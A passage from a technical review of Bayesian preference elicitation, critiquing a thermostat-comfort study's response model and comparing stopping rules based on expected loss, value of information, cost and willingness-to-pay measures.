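The scheme then stayed at 25°C for the remaining four queries, and the occupant was satisfied each time. By the paper's count, it had found the peak in six queries.

For the third occupant, the scheme needed five questions. Four answers narrowed the preferred temperature to between 21.5°C and 22.5°C, and the scheme chose 22°C, the closest setting to the occupant's true preference of 22.1°C.

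For the second occupant, three answers narrowed the peak to between 23°C and 23.5°C, the smallest range the settings allow. The scheme then asked seven more questions, all at one of those two temperatures, and the occupant always answered "warmer" at 23°C and "cooler" at 23.5°C. The scheme settled on 23.5°C, which is the closer setting to the occupant's peak of 23.34°C. But the repeated answers could hardly have shown that, because they give only the direction of the peak, not its distance.

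The expected improvement also did not track how much was left to learn. It was still 0.23 after the seventh answer, then fell to 0.008 when the occupant said "cooler" at 23.5°C for the fourth time, which added no new information. Directional answers reveal very little about the height of the utility curve, so the size of any improvement depends heavily on the prior and on which curves the sampler happens to draw, which may explain the drop. This is a problem for the study's stopping rule, which relies partly on the expected improvement.

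### The answer that teaches the model nothing

An occupant who says "satisfied" has, one would think, given the most useful answer of all. It suggests that the curve is flat at this temperature, and a single-peaked curve is flat at its peak. Awalgaonkar and colleagues say that they read it this way, but their response model doesn't. It makes the probability of answer $y$, when the slope is $s$, proportional to

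$$\Phi(y \cdot s),$$

with $y$ equal to 1, −1 or 0. For "warmer" and "cooler" this is sensible: on a steep upward slope, "warmer" is likely and "cooler" is not. For "satisfied", the product $0 \cdot s$ is zero whatever the slope, and $\Phi(0)$ is always 0.5. Bayes' rule then multiplies the probability of every possible curve by the same 0.5, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 cancels it out. The posterior is exactly what it was before the question, so the occupant has sat at that temperature for half an hour to no purpose.

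The three weights add up to 1.5, so the probability of "satisfied" is one third whatever the slope. A shivering occupant would be as likely to say they are satisfied as a perfectly comfortable one.

An easy fix is to assume that the occupant perceives the slope plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1, and says "satisfied" if the result is within 0.5 of zero. The probability of "satisfied" then depends on the slope.

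| Slope | "Satisfied" under the printed formula | "Satisfied" with a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 38% |
| 1 | 33% | 24% |
| 2 | 33% | 6% |

With the threshold, an answer of "satisfied" multiplies by about six the odds of a flat curve over one with a slope of 2. Brochu and colleagues mention a similar extension to their probit model that would let people say they have no preference between two images.

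The results from the office trial suggest that this flaw, unlike the reversed sign, is more than a slip in the write-up. For each of the six participants, the final 95% credible interval for the best temperature ran from about the highest temperature at which they had said "warmer" to about the lowest at which they had said "cooler". Ten of the twelve ends match to within 0.2°C, and the other two to within 0.7°C. The first participant said "warmer" at 23.5°C, "satisfied" at 24°C and "cooler" at 24.5°C, and the interval was 23.4–24.7°C. If the "satisfied" had counted, the interval would probably have been tighter around 24°C. The intervals look as they would if the software had ignored every "satisfied", though this isn't proof, because someone who is comfortable across the whole gap between "warmer" and "cooler" would leave a wide interval under any model.

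The scheme still finds the right temperature because it learns everything it needs from the answers "warmer" and "cooler". In the first simulated run, five of these answers had narrowed the search to around 25°C before the occupant first said "satisfied". The flaw does make the scheme less efficient, because the model learns nothing from an early query that happens to land on the occupant's favourite temperature.

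### How hard was the test?

The simulated occupants never made a mistake. Awalgaonkar and colleagues write that they drew the answers at random from the response model, but the model they printed would almost certainly have produced errors. It gives "satisfied" a third of the probability, so even an occupant on a very steep slope would give the correct direction only two thirds of the time. Yet all 30 answers in the three runs match the true slope, with 25 correct directions and five answers of "satisfied" at exactly 25°C. Under the printed model, the probability of this is at most one in six million. The occupants must have answered by some other rule, apparently one without errors.

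This matters because error-free answers make the problem easy enough to solve by hand, by repeatedly halving the range. For the first occupant, someone might try 21°C, then 24°C (as far as the 3°C limit allows), then 26°C, and then 25°C, where the occupant is satisfied. This takes four queries, while the scheme took six. Hitting 25°C exactly takes some luck, but halving is never much slower than this. A probabilistic model should do better when people contradict themselves, since halving can't recover from a wrong answer, but the simulations didn't include contradictory answers.

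They compared the scheme with random questioning, running both methods three times per occupant from different starting temperatures. They measured how far the posterior's estimates of the best temperature were from the true one. The scheme got close in fewer queries for all three occupants. It also found the best temperature within ten queries whether it started at 21°C, 24°C or 27°C. But random questioning is easy to beat, because it may try 20.5°C on someone who has just said that 21°C is too cold.

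Another of their tests comes closer to separating the value of the single-peak prior from that of well-chosen questions. They trained three models on five answers each to predict whether the occupant would say "warmer" or "cooler" at other temperatures. One was the single-peak model, and the others were two standard classifiers, logistic regression and a support vector machine. They trained each model once on answers to the scheme's first five queries and once on answers to five random ones. The results below are averages over the three occupants.

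| Model | Correct predictions after five chosen queries | After five random queries |
|---|---|---|
| Single-peak Gaussian process | 99% | 70% |
| Logistic regression | 85% | 69% |
| Support vector machine | 65% | 71% |

The single-peak model did no better than the standard classifiers with random queries, but it did better with queries the scheme chose. Awalgaonkar and colleagues warn that the comparison favours their model because all three simulated curves had a single peak. That makes its failure to beat the classifiers on random queries more surprising. These results suggest that the gain comes from combining the prior with the chosen questions, and that answers near the peak are the most useful to a model that assumes a single peak.

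Three curves are also a very small sample. Brochu and colleagues averaged their results over 20 runs on each of three test functions, which they chose for their difficulty. The one with two parameters has eight false peaks. But the three simulated occupants all had smooth, single-peaked curves, as the scheme assumes. None had a broad plateau or a preferred temperature near the edge of the range, such as 20.5°C or 27.5°C.

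The paper says that its method needs drastically fewer observations than others, but this comparison, too, favours its method. In one of the earlier studies the paper lists, four people gave between 61 and 114 answers each. Those were real people, whose answers vary from day to day, and the researchers wanted to know how comfortable each person was across a range of temperatures, which takes more answers than finding a single favourite.

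The scheme could probably ask fewer questions if it started with more information. Its prior is deliberately vague about the shape of the curve and treats each occupant as unrelated to the others, whereas the prenatal-testing scheme began with the recorded utilities of 51 women. It also assumes that preferences don't change. Awalgaonkar and colleagues recommend repeating the whole procedure each season, so the half-hours add up. Awalgaonkar's doctoral thesis at Purdue University, *Bayesian Methods for Learning and Eliciting Preferences of Occupants in Smart Buildings*, explores ways to ask less. One is to group occupants with similar preferences, so that the scheme can supplement a newcomer's first few answers with other people's. Another is to learn from how people interact with the building, which requires no questions.

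## When would an ideal Bayesian questioner stop?

In the thermostat simulations, expected improvement was a poor guide to how much was left to learn. A better one is the expected loss of stopping now, which is the utility the person would miss, on average, if the scheme recommended its estimated optimum without asking anything more:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_u\Big[\max_x u(x) - u(\hat{x})\Big].$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the estimated optimum, and the average is over the posterior. The simplest rule is to stop once $L$ falls below a fixed threshold. A more demanding rule is to stop when no plan of further questions would reduce the loss by more than the burden of asking them.

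### A threshold on the expected loss

Suppose option A is certain to be worth 0.6 to someone, while option B is worth 1 if they turn out to like it and 0 if they don't, with equal odds. B has an expected utility of 0.5, so the scheme recommends A. The person loses 0.4 if they would have liked B and nothing otherwise, so the expected loss is 0.2.

Now the scheme asks whether they would like B, and people answer this question correctly 80% of the time.

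| | Probability that B is worth 1 | Recommendation | Expected utility | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the question | 0.5 | A | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| After "yes" | 0.8 | B | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| After "no" | 0.2 | A | 0.6 | 0.08 |

The two answers are equally likely, so the expected loss falls to 0.1 on average and the question is worth 0.1. With a threshold of 0.1, the scheme would stop after a "no" but ask again after a "yes". Wrongly recommending B lowers the person's utility by 0.6, compared with 0.4 for A, so the scheme needs more evidence before recommending B.

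Chajewska and colleagues used this rule in a scheme that recommends a prenatal-testing strategy, which covers which test to have, if any, and whether to end the pregnancy after each possible result. Until the expected loss is below the threshold, the patient keeps answering whichever standard gamble question has the highest value of information.

Each gamble needs a probability $p$, and there are infinitely many to choose from. The expected utility of a strategy, plotted against the utility of a single outcome, is a straight line, and the best strategy changes only where two such lines cross. Chajewska and colleagues proved that the most valuable $p$ always lies at one of these crossings, so the questioner has only a short list of values to check.

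The expected loss is harder to compute, because an exact answer would require working out which utility functions favour which strategy. The program estimates it by sampling instead. It draws a utility function from the posterior, finds the best strategy for it, and subtracts the recommended strategy's utility from the best strategy's utility. It repeats this many times and averages the results. In the example with A and B, B would be worth 1 in about 500 of every 1,000 draws, giving a loss of 0.4 each time. The other draws would give no loss, so the average would be near 0.2.

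Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the chance that an average strays far from its true value, gives a number of draws that is sufficient. If no loss can exceed 1, then 12,500 draws are always enough to put the estimate within 0.02 of the true average with 95% confidence. Far fewer are usually enough, since most losses are much smaller than 1.

To test the scheme, they split the 51 recorded utility functions into five groups. They estimated the prior from four groups and ran the scheme on the fifth, with a computer answering the questions from each woman's recorded utilities. They repeated this with each group as the test group and for every possible age of the mother, since age changes the risks. The ranges below cover the different ages.

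| Threshold | Average number of questions | Average true loss at the end | Largest true loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 2.3–3.9 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.28 |
| 0.02 | 5.9–9.0 | 0.001–0.015 | 0.087 |

With the threshold at 0.02, the average true loss stayed below 0.02 at every age, but some women lost much more than the average. The largest loss was more than four times the threshold, and under the looser threshold one recommendation led to a loss of more than a quarter of the distance between the worst outcome and the best. A threshold on expected loss limits the average loss over everyone who might have given the same answers, so one person's loss can still exceed the threshold.

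The scheme's estimate of the loss began well above the true loss and fell to match it as the answers accumulated. Chajewska and colleagues call the scheme safe because an estimate that is too high delays stopping. That safety depends on the prior. With data from so few women, they treated the utilities of different outcomes as unrelated, so an answer about one miscarriage scenario didn't change the scheme's estimate for a similar one. This probably made the scheme more uncertain than it needed to be. With a prior that was too narrow, it would have underestimated the loss and stopped too soon. The women in the test also came from the same study as the prior and never gave a wrong answer. A clinic with a different mix of patients would have less reason to trust the estimate.

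### Is another question worth its cost?

A threshold also takes no account of whether more questions can bring the loss down. Suppose people answer the question about B correctly only 60% of the time, and the threshold is 0.05. The scheme then has to repeat the question until "yes" is six answers ahead or "no" is five ahead, which takes about 22 questions on average. With answers that are right 80% of the time, it would take about three. If each question is as bad for the person as losing 0.01 of utility, the 22 questions cost 0.22, which is more than the 0.2 they stood to lose in the first place. If the answers were no better than coin flips, the scheme would never stop. (All this assumes that the errors are independent, which is generous. Someone who hears the same question 22 times will mostly repeat themselves.)

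The ideal rule therefore includes the cost of asking. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, sets it out as a recursion. Write $p$ for the current posterior, $U^*(p)$ for the expected utility of the best recommendation under it, $p_a$ for the posterior after answer $a$, and $c(q)$ for the cost of question $q$. Leaving out the discount that Boutilier applies to later rewards, the value of the scheme's position is

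$$V(p) = \max\Big\{\,U^*(p),\; \max_q\Big[\sum_a P(a)\,V(p_a) - c(q)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The first term is the value of stopping, and the second is the value of asking the best question and then continuing optimally. The scheme stops when the first is at least as large as the second. $V$ appears on both sides because the value after the next answer includes the option of asking another question. Using the formula requires someone to have already expressed the person's trouble in answering in units of utility.

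Chajewska and colleagues left the effort of answering questions out of their rule but pointed out that it varies. For instance, a second question in a row about the same outcome is easier than one that returns to an outcome from earlier in the interview.

Solving the recursion exactly is rarely possible, so most schemes replace $V(p_a)$ with $U^*(p_a)$, as if the next question would be the last, and stop when no question's value of information exceeds its cost. This works well enough in the example with answers that are right 80% of the time. The question is worth 0.1, so the scheme asks it if the cost is below 0.1.

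The scheme fails when answers are right 60% of the time. A "yes" raises the probability that B is worth 1 to exactly 0.6, which makes B only as good as A, and a "no" lowers it to 0.4. A is still a best choice after either answer, so the answer can't improve the decision, and the scheme stops immediately, however small the burden of asking.

Suppose instead that the scheme may ask two questions at 0.01 each. We can solve the recursion by starting from the end:

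1. After a first "yes", a second "yes" has a probability of 0.52 and would raise B's expected utility to 0.69. A second "no" would bring it back to 0.5, and the scheme would recommend A. The expected utility after the second answer is 0.648, or 0.638 after paying for the question. That beats the 0.6 from stopping, so the scheme should ask again.
2. After a first "no", even a "yes" would only bring B back to 0.5. The scheme should stop and recommend A, for 0.6.
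3. Before the first question, the two cases are equally likely, so asking is worth the average of 0.638 and 0.6, minus 0.01, which is 0.609. That also beats 0.6, so the scheme should ask.

Before costs, the two answers are worth 0.024 together, although the first is worth nothing alone. With no limit on the number of questions, the best plan at this cost per question is to continue until "yes" is three ahead or "no" is one ahead. This takes 2.9 questions on average and leaves the person 0.017 better off after costs. A scheme that looks only one step ahead gains none of this. The same limitation made a useful question look worthless in the choice between a city break and a beach holiday, but it does more harm in a stopping rule because it prevents the interview from starting.

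### Planning the whole interview

Boutilier gives an example with much higher stakes and answers that can be free of error. Six possible outcomes form a circle. The user loves two neighbouring outcomes, worth 0.9 to 1 each, and dislikes the other four, worth at most 0.1 each. Each of six risky decisions leads to one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability. A seventh, safe decision leads to an outcome worth between 0.7 and 0.8.

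The risky decision that matches the pair the user loves is worth about 0.95, but a single answer about one outcome always leaves at least two pairs possible. The best risky decision is then worth at most about 0.73, just below the safe decision's 0.75. No single answer would change the recommendation, so a one-step scheme recommends the safe decision without asking anything. In Boutilier's two sample interviews, the planner asks two or three questions, each with a penalty of 0.02, and finds a decision worth about 0.2 more.

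This kind of planning takes a lot of computation because $V$ must be calculated for every possible posterior. Boutilier approximated $V$ with a quadratic function, fitted before any interview began. For a problem with only four outcomes and six decisions, the fitting took over three hours on a desktop machine of the time. Choosing each question during the interview took a few hundredths of a second.

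But the approximation was too rough. In the seven-outcome example, the two sides of the recursion still differed by about 0.025 on average, while a question cost 0.02. In some runs the planner kept asking about an outcome after it already had enough information to recommend the best decision. Boutilier attributes this to approximation error. Near the ideal rule's stopping point, the values of stopping and continuing are almost equal by definition, so small errors in $V$ can change the decision.

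Cheng and Huan (2025), in *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design*, study physical experiments where the goal is to maximize information about an unknown quantity, minus the cost of the measurements. They use neural networks to learn both which measurement to take next and how much continuing is worth. They prove that, for any fixed way of choosing measurements, it is best to stop when the reward for stopping is at least the expected value of continuing. This is the same comparison as in Boutilier's recursion, with information in place of utility.

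They also show how a fixed threshold can go wrong. In their example, an experimenter stops when the accumulated reward reaches 1.8. In one run, the reward reaches 1.8 after the first measurement, so the experimenter stops and misses larger rewards later. In another, it never reaches 1.8, so the experimenter keeps measuring after the reward has peaked.

One of the test problems, estimating a single number from noisy measurements, has an exact solution. The table gives the information gained minus the total cost, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

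| Cost per measurement | Stop after 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 2.55 | 2.75 | 2.89 |
| 0.25 | 1.95 | 2.05 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| 0.5 | 1.70 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 0.89 |

Free measurements are always worth taking. At a cost of 0.25 the best number is two, and at 0.5 it is one. In the middle row, stopping one measurement too early or too late loses less than 0.1, which is encouraging for anyone who can't solve the recursion exactly. The loss from such an error is small when each measurement adds only a little less than the one before.

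In their hardest problem, a moving sensor could take up to four measurements to locate the source of a contaminant, each reducing the reward by 0.5, and every move affected where it could go next. With ordinary training, the networks learned to stop after 2.4 measurements on average, which was too early. Untrained networks choose poor measurements, so continuing appears worthless. The program then stops early in its practice runs and gets no data on what later measurements could reveal. At the beginning of training, Cheng and Huan therefore overrode most decisions to stop, then gradually let more of them stand. The networks then learned to take slightly more than three measurements and earned a substantially higher reward. A program that practises its interviews on simulated people could also learn to stop too early if it begins by asking them bad questions.

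### When one step ahead might be enough

Bıyık and colleagues avoid the planning problem by changing what the scheme is trying to achieve. Their robot wants bits of information about the utility function, and it pays for each question in the same currency. They state a theorem that it should stop if and only if

$$\max_q\big[\mathrm{IG}(q) - c(q)\big] < 0,$$

which means that even the best available question costs more than it is expected to reveal. The answer that is right 60% of the time is no obstacle here. It yields 0.029 bits, so the robot asks for it if the price is lower than that.

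The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a question reveals no more on average if asked later than if asked now. If every question would now reveal less than its cost, the same holds for every question in a longer list, and so for the list as a whole. Conversely, if some question would reveal at least as much as its cost, asking it does no harm on average.

This argument holds for a list of questions that the robot fixes in advance. It can fail when the robot chooses later questions based on earlier answers, as it does in active elicitation. Suppose nine customers in ten want tea, and the rest want coffee, half of them strong and half weak. Asking "tea or coffee?" yields 0.47 bits. Asking "strong coffee or weak?" yields only 0.1, because the tea drinkers answer at random. If each question carries a penalty of 0.5 bits, neither is worth asking on its own, and by the theorem the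 robot should stop. But it could ask the first question and go on to the second only if the customer wants coffee. The first question gives a net loss of 0.03 bits. One time in ten, the robot asks the second, which yields a full bit minus the 0.5 penalty and so adds 0.05 bits on average. The plan has a net gain of about 0.02 bits.

In the journal version, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) acknowledge the underlying problem, which is that information gain is not "adaptive submodular". That property would make returns diminish even when later questions depend on earlier answers. They no longer offer the 63% guarantee for choosing one question at a time, but they keep the stopping theorem with the same proof. The one-step rule is an approximation here too, though the error may be small in practice, as it is in the tea shop.

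The theorem also requires that the response model be right, that the search find the best question, not just a good one, and that questions not become less burdensome as the interview goes on. Chajewska and colleagues' remark about second questions on the same outcome suggests that they sometimes do become less burdensome. The theorem ignores whether the information is useful, so a scheme that follows it would accept a burden equivalent to almost one bit of information to learn which gaming laptop the customer prefers.

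Bıyık and colleagues tested the rule on their four simulated tasks. They set a lower cost for questions in which the two movements differed mainly in one feature, such as speed, because people might find these easier to interpret. They tuned a constant in the cost formula on 100 simulated users. For each user, they found the constant that would have made the rule stop once three successive questions had brought the learned weights little closer to the true ones. They then tested the average of these constants on 100 new users. In all four tasks, the rule stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. They report similar results when every question cost the same.

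This shows that the rule works as intended for a given cost, but not that the cost was right. The constant was based on where learning levelled off, without regard to users' patience. The researchers could identify that point only because they knew the simulated users' true weights. The study with real people used a fixed number of questions, so the rule was never used to decide when to stop questioning them.

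### Expected improvement against cost

Bayesian optimisation searches for the best of many options when each is expensive to try, as when a company trains a neural network with different settings. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping when no untried option has an expected improvement greater than the cost of trying it. The paper judges a search by its regret, which is how far the final choice falls short of the best option, plus the total cost of its trials.

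The rule comes from a puzzle called Pandora's box. A searcher has several closed boxes, each with an uncertain prize and a price for opening it, and may keep only the best prize found. The economist Martin Weitzman solved the puzzle in 1979 by giving each box a fair value, which is the size of the prize in hand at which the expected gain from opening the box equals its price. The searcher should open the boxes in descending order of fair value and stop when the best prize so far is at least as large as the fair value of every unopened box.

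Option B is a simple example of a box. Suppose trying B reveals exactly what it is worth but lowers utility by 0.1. With a prize of $g$ in hand, the expected improvement is $0.5(1-g)$, which equals 0.1 when $g = 0.8$. Trying B is therefore worthwhile for someone who has only A, at 0.6, but not for someone who already has a prize worth 0.85.

Weitzman's solution is optimal if the boxes are unrelated. In Bayesian optimisation they are related, since a good result at one setting suggests good results at similar settings, so Xie and colleagues recompute the fair values after every trial. The resulting search is no longer guaranteed to be optimal. They prove the weaker result that, on average, it does no worse than stopping after the first trial. The proof requires the search to choose its trials either by fair value or by expected improvement per unit of cost. Every trial it makes then has an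 expected improvement at least as large as its cost.

The same result limits the average total cost. If the first option is expected to fall 0.4 short of the best, and each trial costs 0.01, that average can't exceed 0.41, the cost of 41 trials. This limit is loose, but several other rules did worse in the experiments than stopping immediately, because their designers had aimed for low regret and ignored the cost of the trials.

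An elicitation scheme can't adopt the rule unchanged, because a person's answer can be wrong, whereas opening a box reveals its value. Trying B is worth 0.2 to someone who has A, but a first question about B is worth nothing if people answer correctly 60% of the time. B's expected improvement is 0.2 in both cases, so the rule would keep the scheme asking as long as the burden of a question was below 0.2. Using the one-step value of information makes a scheme stop too soon, while using expected improvement can make it ask too much. Xie and colleagues leave noisy observations to future work.

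They compared their rule with six others, including rules that stop when a bound on regret is small or when results level off. On artificial functions drawn from the search's own prior, their rule came close to the best stopping time in hindsight, even with eight adjustable parameters. The more realistic tests used records of trained neural networks that listed each network's accuracy and training time. One collection, LCBench, covers 2,000 combinations of training settings on each of 35 data sets.

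On LCBench, the results depended on how the search chose its trials and how it weighed training time against accuracy. With trials chosen by expected improvement per unit of cost, the new rule came first among the seven on 37% to 40% of the data sets and in the top three on 69% to 80%. With trials chosen by fair value, it came first on 20% to 29% and in the top three on 60% to 74%. A rule picked at random would come first 14% of the time and in the top three 43%. The new rule was therefore the best single choice, though some other rule beat it on most data sets. On the 20 larger data sets, it did better, coming first on 30% to 60%.

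The other collection, NATS-Bench, covers 32,768 network designs on three sets of images. On two of those sets, two much simpler rules had a lower average of regret plus cost than the new rule. One stops when the best result hasn't changed for five trials. The other stops when the improvement over the last five trials is tiny compared with the spread of all the results so far. Neither uses an estimate of expected loss or any cost. The theory behind the new rule assumes that the search has the right prior, which may not hold for real networks.

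No people answered questions in any of these tests. The program recorded exact error rates, and the costs were training times, which cloud providers bill for. Xie and colleagues also barred every rule from stopping during the first 20 trials, because the model's settings fluctuate too much at first for any stopping signal to be reliable. The longest interview that Chajewska and colleagues replayed took 16 questions, so it would have ended before any of the seven rules could have stopped it.

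## Why is the loss from stopping too early so hard to put a number on?

Awalgaonkar and colleagues write that questioning would ideally stop once the expected loss falls below a threshold, but they use a heuristic because an occupant's losses are hard to quantify objectively. They don't explain why, but there are at least four reasons. Utility has no natural unit. A person's choices depend on both how much they care and how carefully they answer, and the two are hard to separate. Questions take time or annoy people, and someone has to convert that into utility. The loss is also calculated from a model, so errors in the model make it wrong too.

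### A threshold needs a unit

Suppose a scheme stops when the expected loss is below 0.1, and the current estimate is 0.05. Multiplying every utility by ten changes neither the person's preferences, even among lotteries, nor the option the scheme recommends. But it raises the expected loss to 0.5, so the scheme keeps asking.

The loss is even harder to measure if utility is purely ordinal, as an appendix to the thermostat paper assumes. Any transformation that preserves the order is then allowed, such as an exponential. Suppose three temperatures have utilities of 1, 2 and 3. Moving from the best to the middle temperature loses as much utility as moving from the middle to the worst. After an exponential transformation, the first move loses 12.7 and the second loses 4.7. So if utility is purely ordinal, we can't even say which of two losses is larger. The expected improvement that the paper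 uses has the same problem, because it also depends on the gaps between utilities.

Standard gambles measure the gaps between utilities and give them a unit. Chajewska and colleagues set the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0, so a loss of 0.02, their threshold, is as bad as moving two percentage points of probability from the best outcome to the worst.

The meaning of a given loss still depends on which outcomes serve as the endpoints of the scale. Suppose a worker's best temperature is 24°C, the worst is 28°C, and being half a degree off loses 0.05. If the designer extends the scale to 35°C, which the worker finds ten times as bad as 28°C, the loss from the same half degree falls to 0.005. With a threshold of 0.01, the scheme could now stop asking, even though no thermostat in the building goes to 35°C.

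Fixed endpoints also hide how much the outcomes matter to each person. Someone who hardly notices the difference between 20°C and 28°C gets a scale from 0 to 1, and so does someone who is miserable at 28°C. The same threshold therefore requires equal precision on that scale for both people.

Utilities are also hard to measure. Chajewska and colleagues cite evidence that different elicitation methods give very different results for the same person. Even within the standard gamble, the result depends on whether the interviewer varies the probability by halving the range, alternating high and low values, or lowering it in small steps. If two of these procedures put the same outcome at 0.70 and 0.75, the measurement is too imprecise to support a threshold of 0.02.

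Another way to remove the unit is to compare the current value with the starting value. One rule that Xie and colleagues tested stops when the expected improvement per unit of cost falls to about 1% of the median of its first 20 values. *Cost-Sensitive Freeze-thaw Bayesian Optimization for Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning* (2025), which is about choosing training settings for neural networks, instead scales regret by rough estimates of the best and worst utility the search could achieve. Multiplying every utility by ten would not change either rule's decisions.

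But a relative threshold removes the unit by ignoring how much is at stake. If one person's expected loss starts at 0.4 and another's at 0.004, a rule that stops at 1% of the starting loss keeps asking until they reach 0.004 and 0.00004. The second person has to answer questions even though their loss starts at the level where the first person can stop. The starting loss also depends mostly on the prior, so a vaguer prior raises it and allows the scheme to stop with a larger loss.

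### Caring more or answering more carefully

Choices do contain some information about the size of a preference, because people make fewer mistakes when the gap in utility is large. But in the probit formula from the first section, the chance of choosing A over B depends only on $(u(A)-u(B))/\sigma$, the gap divided by the noise. If we multiply both utilities and the noise by ten, this ratio and the probability of every answer stay the same, so no number of choices could distinguish the two cases. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proves the equivalent result for the logit model: multiplying the utilities by a constant has the same effect on choices as multiplying the person's sensitivity to them by that constant.

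The usual response is to set the noise to 1. Awalgaonkar and colleagues do this, reasoning that the height of the utility curve can absorb any difference. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) includes a noise term in its probit formula for Gaussian processes, but its formula for training language models has no noise setting, which is equivalent to fixing the noise at 1. This does no harm if the aim is only to find the best option, but it matters for a loss because every utility gap is now in units of the person's own noise.

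Consider three workers who all prefer 24°C to 22°C.

| Worker | True gap in utility | True noise | Chooses 24°C | Gap inferred with noise set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.2 | 0.1 | 92% | 2.0 |
| Distracted | 0.2 | 0.4 | 64% | 0.5 |
| Distracted, but cares more | 0.8 | 0.4 | 92% | 2.0 |

The careful worker and the distracted one care equally, but the careful one seems to care four times as much. The careful worker also looks identical to the third worker, who does care four times as much. If the scheme stops at an expected loss of 0.1 noise units, that is 0.01 on the true scale for the careful worker and 0.04 for the two distracted workers. A person who answers carefully therefore faces a stricter threshold and may be asked more questions. The true figures assume a common scale for all three workers, which nobody could infer from their choices.

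Noise units are useful because they show how noticeable a loss is. When two options differ by 0.1 noise units, people pick the better one only 53% of the time, so they would hardly notice getting the worse one. But a difference can be easy to notice and still not matter much. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two improvements to a chatbot's answer, one correcting an obvious spelling mistake and the other correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the corrected version in both cases, so if we inferred importance from choice rates, we would value the two corrections equally.

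*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* points out that fixing the utilities of the best and worst outcomes at 1 and 0 separates utility from noise. This method must then estimate the noise instead of also setting it to 1, because under the logit model a noise of 1 would mean that a person chooses even the best outcome over the worst only 73% of the time.

Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, take this approach to gambles over money. They set the utility of the largest sum to 1 and that of no money to 0, then estimate the utility curve and the noise together. They acknowledge that the choices alone determine only the ratio of the two, so separating them depends entirely on the fixed endpoints.

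Estimating how noisy someone's answers are takes more answers than a short interview provides. Chen and Liu cite evidence that people facing the same risky choice again make the same choice about 75–85% of the time. Suppose someone faces one choice ten times and picks A eight times. With a uniform prior, the 95% credible interval for the probability of picking A is 48% to 94%. Under the logit model, that interval corresponds to a utility gap of roughly zero to 2.7 times the noise setting $s$. Pooling answers to different questions would help, but a real scheme would also have to learn the rest of the utility function from those answers.

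The time people take to answer offers some extra evidence. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) notes that people answer faster when their preference is stronger, and finds that response times add the most information in those cases. The choice itself is then almost certain, so it reveals little about the size of the gap. *Time will tell* (2018) shows that response times can often reveal which option someone prefers without assumptions about the distribution of the noise. But some people answer everything quickly, so response times don't provide a common unit either. And if people immediately spot both an obvious spelling mistake and an obvious medical one, their response times won't distinguish the two.

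### Asking what an improvement is worth

A more direct approach is to measure utility in something that already has a unit. *QUIVER* (2026) does this by asking people to adjust one feature of an option until they like it as much as another option. Suppose someone comparing two flats says the worse one would be as good as the other if its rent were £80 a month lower. The gap between the flats is then worth £80 a month to them, whatever the scale of the utility function. *QUIVER* treats these answers as more informative than simple choices but more mentally demanding, so a scheme that uses them to decide when to stop has already asked the person for more effort.

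When the feature is money, economists call this willingness to pay. For over 25,000 pairs of chatbot answers, Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers what they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. The labellers reported that this took about 6–10% longer than just choosing the better answer.

They then tested whether the amounts predicted labellers' overall preferences. Labellers judged three prompts on which two versions of a language model gave different answers, then said which version they preferred overall. Adjusting the model according to the stated payments favoured a version they liked at least as much as the other in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% using the choices alone. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the payments were right 92% of the time and the choices 33%. So the amounts contain information about strength of preference that the choices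 lack.

The dollar amounts that labellers named are less reliable as a unit. No money changed hands, and people may name larger sums when they don't have to pay. The method also assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to a person as the last. Before training, Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation to make them comparable across labellers. This is reasonable for deciding which improvements matter most to a labeller, but the results are no longer in dollars, so a scheme for deciding when to stop asking couldn't compare them with the cost of the labeller's time.

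### The price of a question

Even a perfect utility scale doesn't determine how many minutes of questions a gain of 0.01 is worth. Xie and colleagues convert between gains and time with an explicit rate, $\lambda$. If an engineer would spend 1,000 seconds of computing to raise a model's accuracy by 0.01, then $\lambda$ is $0.01/1000$, or $10^{-5}$ per second.

The same arithmetic works for a person. If someone would give up a minute for a utility gain of 0.01, a 15-second question is equivalent to a utility loss of 0.0025. If they would give up ten minutes for that gain, the loss is 0.00025. Xie and colleagues say that whoever sets the problem should fix $\lambda$, and that users shouldn't tune it by trial and error. In their own tests, they chose values that neither ended the process after only a few trials nor made the loss from each trial negligible. Those values are sensible for comparing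 stopping rules, but a designer can't use them to work out what a patient's minute is worth. Published figures for the utility lost per question are mostly assumptions. Boutilier deducted 0.02 per question in his sample interviews, and *When to Ask a Question* (2026) deducts 0.3 in a simulation with sushi preferences, on a different utility scale.

When there is no obvious rate, Xie and colleagues derive one from a budget:

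$$\lambda = \frac{U}{B-C},$$

where $U$ is how far the first option is expected to fall short of the best, $B$ is the budget and $C$ is the cost of the first trial. If $U$ is 0.4, the budget is 11 minutes and the first trial takes one minute, then $\lambda$ is 0.04 per minute. They prove that their rule then keeps the average total cost within the budget. Multiplying every utility by ten multiplies $\lambda$ by ten as well, so the search stops at the same point.

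This replaces a question few people could answer with the question of how long the interview may take, which most people could answer. But somebody still has to choose the 11 minutes. The rate can also make the rule stop with much of the budget unused, in which case Xie and colleagues suggest halving $\lambda$ each time the rule would stop. Neither the rule nor the guarantee covers answers that may be wrong.

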